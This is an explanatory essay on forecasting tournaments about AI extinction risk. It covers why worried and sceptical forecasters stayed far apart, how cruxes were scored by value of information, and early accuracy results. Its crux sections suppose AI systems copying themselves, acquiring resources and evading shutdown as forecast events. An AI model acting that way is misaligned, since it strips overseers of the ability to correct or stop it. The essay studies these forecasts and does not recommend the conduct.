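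It is reasonable here to test whether a group is also unusual on other questions, but the correlation can't show which group is biased. Superforecasters earned their name on questions that resolved within about two years, where dramatic change is rare, and they may have carried over the habit of expecting little change to their forecasts for 2100. Some of the dangers are also connected. Someone who expects very capable AI has a reason to worry more about engineered viruses, because AI could help people make them.

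Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Several participants later explained why in comments under the announcement. One, whose team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, had spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast, then waited more than a week for most replies and had forgotten the details by the time they came. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Many participants probably never absorbed the other side's case, so their failure to change their minds is weak evidence of how good that case was.

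Any particular figure below 1% is also hard to take literally, because the wording of the question may have affected it. In the institute's separate survey of the public, asking for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million compared with asking for percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, but couldn't say how much less. Even an effect a hundred-thousandth as large would change an answer tenfold, which is more than the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI. The wording probably didn't create that gap, since both groups answered in the same format.

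### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The 2023 project was partly a response to complaints that the tournament's participants hadn't engaged with each other enough. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in December 2025.

The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% in the tournament. The institute expected the 11 worried participants to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Before the debate, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on AI risk. For the next eight weeks the two sides argued on a forum, and every fortnight each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Staff moderated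 about 35 of these calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The final medians of the two groups were 20%, or odds of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8), and 0.12%, or odds of about 0.0012. The higher odds were about 208 times the lower, down from 333 times at the start. The gap therefore shrank by a factor of only 1.6 in odds, although it shrank by a fifth in percentage points. At that rate, closing it would take about 11 more projects of the same kind. The nearest members of the two groups were much closer than the medians, since the most worried sceptic ended at 2% and the least worried member of the other group at 2.4%.

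Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had changed their mind about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, four lowered their estimates and five raised them, not counting one who raised theirs only to correct a typing error.

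People in other structured debates do not often abandon their positions either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said at least one side's beliefs had shifted, 24% said neither side's had, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the two sides had not properly engaged with each other, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things later, or they disagreed about something broader than AI.

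The researchers found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they had engaged poorly with each other's arguments. At the end, they asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory shouldn't count for much without real examples. The worried participants argued that many separate things would have to go right, that nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue human aims, and that competition makes companies careless. Each side described the other's arguments much as the other side did. One sceptic, when presenting the worried side's case, wrote that the sceptics had given no convincing reason to dismiss instrumental convergence.

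The check was limited because the researchers judged for themselves how well the summaries matched, and didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Sceptics also often attributed to the worried side the argument that people should guard against extreme dangers even if they are unlikely, which is a reason to act rather than a reason to think the danger probable. Members of the worried side seldom made this argument.

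Still, these sceptics could state the argument and say where they rejected it, unlike the experts in Field's survey who had never heard the main terms. The institute picked the 11 sceptics because they were still below 1% in the tournament. That filter wasn't severe, since the median superforecaster had been at 0.38%, but it excluded anyone the tournament had already persuaded. Their continued doubt is therefore weaker evidence against new considerations than it would be if they were competent newcomers who had studied the case. The worried participants were even less like newcomers, because the institute had chosen them as good advocates for their side.

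### How to score a crux

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, events before 2030 should bring their views closer. Staff and participants thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four others, some of which were more careful versions of cruxes among the 33. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

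To compare the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each one's value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to reduce her uncertainty. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, set out the formula:

value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is her present probability of catastrophe, q is the chance that the crux event happens, and p₁ and p₀ are her probabilities of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't. H measures uncertainty:

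H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

It is 0 for someone who is certain and 1 for someone at 50%.

In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Her uncertainty now is H(20%), or 0.722. After she learns the answer, it will be 0.855 or 0.627, which averages 0.35 × 0.855 + 0.65 × 0.627, or about 0.707. The answer would therefore reduce her uncertainty by 0.015 on average, about 2% of the reduction from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Even so, the question would have ranked among the best for the worried group.

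A likelihood ratio would measure only how strong the evidence is if the event happens, while the value of information also accounts for how likely the event is. For instance, the median sceptic would have moved from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI had caused two disasters, the second deadlier than the first. But sceptics gave this only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030, so the question had very little value of information for them.

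Each participant's most informative question removed a median of 5.3% of the uncertainty among the worried participants and 9.5% among the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two imaginary people for whom a question would be about that informative.

| | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Present probability of catastrophe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux event happens | 20% | 20% |
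| Probability of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together, so the researchers also measured how much each answer should reduce the disagreement. In their example of a near-perfect crux, Alice thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% and Bob thinks it is 40%. They agree that catastrophe is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't, but Alice puts the chance of that transformation at 1% and Bob puts it at 44%. Their disagreement about catastrophe comes from their disagreement about economic growth, so by 2030 they would almost entirely agree about catastrophe.

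The project found nothing like this. The best crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

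Part of the reason is that someone who gives a probability of 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Any event that would sharply raise the sceptics' estimate therefore had to be one they thought improbable. If METR reached that conclusion, the sceptics' median would rise tenfold to 1%, while the worried group's would be about 25%. The two groups would then be a factor of 33 apart, compared with almost 300 if METR didn't reach it. The expected narrowing of 5% therefore makes the question look less important than it might turn out to be.

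The two sides might also disagree about whether the event had happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong thought one of the criteria was much harder to meet than the rest, because advanced models need specialised hardware that a team of human engineers would have to set up. Rosenberg and colleagues mention a related difficulty. Someone who fears AI may picture a system resisting shutdown by defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory result that only technically meets the definition.

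Some questions were useless to both sides for this reason. One asked whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence. A worried participant said he would hardly update, because instrumental convergence wasn't difficult to demonstrate. A sceptic said such results would just mean that people wouldn't trust AI to act on its own. The two had different theories of what the results would indicate, as Dora and Emil did about their signals, so publishing more demonstrations would not have helped.

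The most informative event due by 2030, for each side, was whether people like themselves changed their minds. Worried participants would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, and sceptics would raise theirs to 1% if the median superforecaster reached 5%. The median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate in response to the alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly assumed that their peers would change their minds only because of surprising new information. Deferring to peers for that reason would be sensible, but it doesn't identify a consideration, since nobody had to say what the information might be. A group could also be slow to react to good evidence if everyone in it is waiting for the others.

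Someone may still find a better crux, but good cruxes are hard to find even for ordinary questions. Dai and colleagues asked eight AI models to propose cruxes for 293 questions on Polymarket, a betting site whose prices work roughly as probabilities. They scored each crux by how far the price moved around the time it was answered. Even the strongest models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. The models couldn't question the institute's participants, though. Testing a crux for a question about 2100 this way would also require a market that people trust to last that long.

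### What they expected in the longer run

The two sides were much closer on some questions about the more distant future.

| Question | Worried median | Sceptical median | Gap in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 20% | 0.12% | 208 times |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100? | 32% | 1% | 47 times |
| Will at least one of several very bad AI outcomes happen within 1,000 years? | 40% | 30% | 1.6 times |
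| Will AI outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100? | 88% | 90% | 1.2 times, with sceptics higher |

The last row shows that the sceptics did not dismiss powerful AI as science fiction, but they expected a long delay between AI that is better than people at most mental work and AI that runs the world. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Some sceptics argued that a long tail of tasks would still need people, and that a dangerous system would need physical abilities as well as mental ones.

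The near-agreement over 1,000 years is weaker evidence of shared views than it looks. The bad outcomes included a halving of the population and very low human well-being, as well as extinction, so someone could reach 30% without thinking extinction likely. There is also little evidence to constrain forecasts over such a long period. People who feel they know almost nothing about the year 2800 may settle on a middling number, and two groups can do this for different reasons.

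The sceptics' answers show how much depended on timing. If their 30% were spread evenly over the 1,000 years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, roughly comparable to the 1% they gave to AI killing most people this century. But if AI became dominant by 2045, they would have to explain why the dangers they expected over a millennium wouldn't also come sooner. They could still answer that a longer period allows many more kinds of failure.

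### Trust in long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides also differed on matters beyond AI, including how far they trusted arguments with many steps. In the made-up case at the beginning, two people who differed only in that trust had odds about 8 times apart. A difference of that size would leave a factor of about 25 to explain here. Differing trust could explain more if the worried side relied on several separate arguments, but not in proportion to their number, because someone who distrusts the first long argument will probably distrust the others for the same reason.

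Trust in theoretical arguments can be a prior, but people can also learn it from experience. Some superforecasters may have learned from having many predictions scored that elaborate stories about the future tend to be wrong. Those predictions were about the next year or two, so the lesson may not apply to a new technology over 80 years. The worried participants may have learned the opposite from seeing AI advance faster than sceptics expected. The Forecasting Research Institute would like to test whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast less accurately, and whether the same people trust them in other disputes. Without such a test, neither side can show that experience justifies its attitude.

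Temperament may contribute too. The institute's staff noticed that sceptics answered emails more readily and were more likely to meet deadlines, and early readers suggested that the worried group might be more open to new experiences. These are informal impressions, and they don't show which group's estimates of extinction risk are more accurate.

### Where the participants came from

Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped lead, paid for the project. Its staff recommended the first worried participants and some of the sceptics' reading, and it supplied one of the experts for the three question sessions. The institute then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists, including at other research organisations in the same field.

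This was a sensible way to find people who could present the worried case well. If strong advocates can't persuade capable sceptics in eight weeks, weaker advocates probably wouldn't either. But the 11 people came from overlapping professional circles, so by Goldman's rule their agreement adds little support for the view they shared. The sceptics also all came from the same tournament, and most belonged to the same forecasting community.

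The 2022 tournament had a milder version of this problem. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that taking part was a much stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who signed up and stayed were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The commenter suggested recruiting a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields. That would help, but academics who agreed to spend months discussing existential risks might be just as unusual.

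### The first forecasts to come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of tournament participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

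The two groups tied overall, but not on AI. Both underestimated its progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio in favour of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
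| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Experts gave the olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so it favours the experts' view of AI progress by about 3.7 to 1 (8.6 ÷ 2.3). An outsider who had thought the two views equally likely should now be 79% confident in the experts' view. The experts still forecast the result poorly, with a median date of 2030, but the superforecasters' median was 2035.

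Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which is far too high because the results aren't independent. All four came from rapid improvement in the same kind of AI system, so anyone who underestimated that improvement once was likely to do so four times. The right figure is probably closer to the 3.7 for the olympiad than to 65.

The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the two groups had predicted 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on climate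 technology, where it was slow. This suggests that part of their advantage on AI came from a general expectation of rapid progress rather than special knowledge of AI, though so few questions provide only weak evidence.

Neither group beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. These methods did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change, but not that it beat the extrapolated trends.

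### Why little of this carries over to extinction

Suppose an outsider treats each group's opinions as a package, so that being right about the olympiad also counts as support for the group's estimate of extinction. She starts by giving equal weight to the experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%, which averages to 1.7%. The olympiad result makes her 79% confident in the experts' package, which raises her estimate to 0.79 × 3% + 0.21 × 0.38%, or about 2.4%. Even on this generous assumption, a result that clearly favours the experts hardly changes her estimate.

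The assumption is also doubtful because the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. It had earlier reported that people who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe, and it hoped this skill might be an early sign of reliability, but scores based on real events have not shown the same pattern. However, the comparison covered every subject, and accuracy on AI questions alone might be more closely related to views about AI risk.

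People can also agree about the near future and disagree sharply about extinction. In the tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. When both sides make the same prediction, its coming true doesn't support one side over the other. An olympiad medal also has little bearing on whether a very capable system would want to harm people, whether it could kill everyone, or whether governments would stop it. The sceptics in the 2023 project already expected AI to surpass people at most mental work by 2100, and they based most of their doubt on those later steps.

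The result does matter for timing. A forecaster who gave extinction a low probability because she thought very powerful AI was centuries away should raise her estimate if AI keeps advancing faster than she expected. A forecaster who thinks killing everyone is nearly impossible at any level of intelligence has much less reason to. The institute can't distinguish these two forecasters by their accuracy scores in the tournament, but it could by asking the same participants the crux questions again.

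### What 2030 could add

The next group of tournament questions and nearly all the cruxes from the 2023 project come due in 2030. One tournament question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (99% against 91%).

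The METR crux is similarly lopsided. If METR or a similar group finds the three abilities, the result will favour the worried participants' forecasts over the sceptics' by about 25 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the sceptics' forecasts by 99 ÷ 75, or about 1.3 to 1. People who say that dramatic events are unlikely gain a little credit each time nothing dramatic happens, but can lose all of it when something does. An outsider who checks the results in 2030 should therefore combine all the questions, including those where nothing dramatic happened, before deciding which side forecast better.
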